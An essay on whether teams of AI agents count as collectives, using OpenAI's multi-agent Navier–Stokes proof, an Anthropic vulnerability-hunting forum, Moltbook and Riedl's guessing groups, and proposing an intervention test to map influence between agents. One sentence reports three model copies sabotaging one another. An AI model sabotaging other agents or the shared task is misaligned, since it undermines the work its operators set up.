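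In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents ran on a single internal model and worked in groups, and could communicate within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

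These agents had different instructions as well as different memories. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts, so some of the information passed between groups went through a channel that OpenAI's staff had set up.

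The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. If 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each sent about 270 messages on average, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. That would mean long stretches of separate work with regular contact, much like a large research project. The real pattern could be very different, because some agents may have sent thousands of messages and others none.

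The number of messages is also poor evidence of a collective. Moltbook has an enormous number of posts, but most seem to affect nobody. To call the 10,000 agents a collective based on their communication, we would need to know who received each message, whether they read it, and whether it changed what they did next. We would also want to trace the finished proof back through the messages. The communication was essential if the proof combined steps from many agents who had built on one another's work. If one agent found every important step and the rest tried ideas that came to nothing, the group was mostly a way of making many attempts.

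We would also need to know how the same agents would have done without messages. Anthropic made a smaller comparison of this kind, with agents looking for security flaws in software. It gave 45 copies of a model the same prompt and a shared forum, and compared them with agents working separately. With Claude Mythos Preview, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token in the core of each program. In total, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, but the separate agents were told to look only in the core, and about half of the team's flaws were elsewhere.

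The forum therefore had no clear advantage in efficiency, but the 45 copies became different from one another. They started with the same weights and instructions, but built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

The Navier–Stokes proof could also be compared with one agent's attempt on the same budget, as Fan and colleagues recommend, but this would be expensive. Willison (2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. One agent would also have needed far longer than 88 hours to write that many tokens.

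### The three cases on each view

The five views of what a collective is don't agree about these cases.

| View | Riedl's groups | Moltbook | Navier–Stokes agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group is only its members | Ten agents, if each running copy counts as one | Over two million agents | About 10,000 agents |
| Interaction makes a collective | Yes, through the feedback | Only in a few threads | Probably |
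| Some groups are agents | Only in a very thin sense | No | Possibly, with OpenAI's staff included |
| Being a unit is a matter of degree | More so when agents think about the others | Very little | Unknown |
| All intelligence is collective | Yes, within each copy and perhaps between them | Yes, within each agent | Yes, within each copy and probably between them |

On the plural view, we have to decide what an agent is before we can say how many members a group has. If the agent is the model, each of Riedl's groups had one member playing ten parts, much as López de Sa's judge is one person holding two offices. A good reason to count each context as a separate agent instead is that a copy has access only to what is in its own context, whereas the judge knows in each office what they learned in the other.

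OpenAI's run provides another reason. OpenAI moved its agents to a better version of the model when one became available partway through. If an agent were its weights, this would have replaced every agent with a new one. It seems more natural to say that the same agents carried on with better abilities, provided that they kept their notes.

On the interaction view, Riedl's groups count as collectives even though the agents never communicate directly, because each guess affects the feedback and the feedback affects the next guesses. Moltbook's two million agents do not form one collective on this view, because only a few threads contain real exchanges.

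Riedl's groups are a little like List and Pettit's cylinder-righting robot. They have a target and a record of earlier misses, and they try again after each miss, whatever the hidden number is. But such a group can't form a view about anything else, and nobody speaks for it. The Navier–Stokes group pursued its aim for days through many failed approaches, which is closer to what List and Pettit had in mind. However, OpenAI chose the problem, moved agents to it from other problems, and decided which insights to pass on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. If there was a group agent, it may have been the mathematicians and the AI agents together.

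One test would be whether the agents kept their conclusions consistent. If one agent discovered that a step was false after a thousand others had started to rely on it, the correction would spread through a group agent and the others would stop relying on the step, whereas a set of separate attempts would contain both the mistake and its refutation.

On the view that being a unit is a matter of degree, copies of a model are more like genetically identical cells when they share a goal as well as weights. Such cells pass Gardner and Grafen's test, and they all gain from the same outcome. A copy's success depends on the instructions it receives, so identical weights did not stop the three copies from sabotaging one another.

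If all intelligence is collective, a single copy is already a collective. Riedl and Rosas describe research on attention heads, the parts of a language model that pick out which earlier words matter. Heads in the middle layers carried more synergistic information, and disabling them hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant heads did. An untrained model showed no such pattern. This suggests that the parts of one model work together, but it does not show whether ten copies of the model form another collective.

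### Counting by intervention

AI teams are unusually well suited to the kind of test that Doubrovinski's result requires. A researcher can save the complete state of a team, change one agent's notes, and restart the team from the same point, which is impossible with a committee or a shoal. Because the models choose words partly at random, the researcher would need to run the team many times both with and without the change. Comparing what the other agents do in the two sets of runs shows how much of the change reached them.

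Repeating this for every agent, or for a sample in a large team, would show which agents affect which others and by how much. Agents would count as one unit if they pass on nearly everything to one another, and as separate units if they pass on almost nothing. As with Doubrovinski's patterns, the range of tolerances would show how definite each division is.

We can partly predict this test's result for Riedl's game. Each round of feedback has two possible answers as long as the game continues, so it carries at most one bit. Over 20 rounds, an agent can learn at most 20 bits about another agent's guesses, which could contain up to 113 bits. At any tolerance between 20 and 93 bits, the test would therefore count ten separate individuals, even in the groups that Riedl describes as integrated. The two results are compatible because Riedl's tests measure whether the group's behaviour is coherent,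 which it can be even when each agent learns little about the others' guesses.

Nobody has published such a map for the Navier–Stokes agents. Researchers might start with the smaller team of nearly 100 OpenAI agents that solved a related problem, the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. They could remove one useful result from one agent's notes and see whether the rest of the team still reached the solution and, if so, how much later.

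Even with a complete map, the right way to count a team depends on the purpose. A team might have 10,000 contexts, fall into 40 clusters of agents that strongly affect one another, and offer only as much independent judgement as ten unrelated experts. The number of contexts matters for knowing how much work the team can divide up, the number of clusters for finding units within it, and the equivalent number of experts for deciding how far to trust a unanimous vote.
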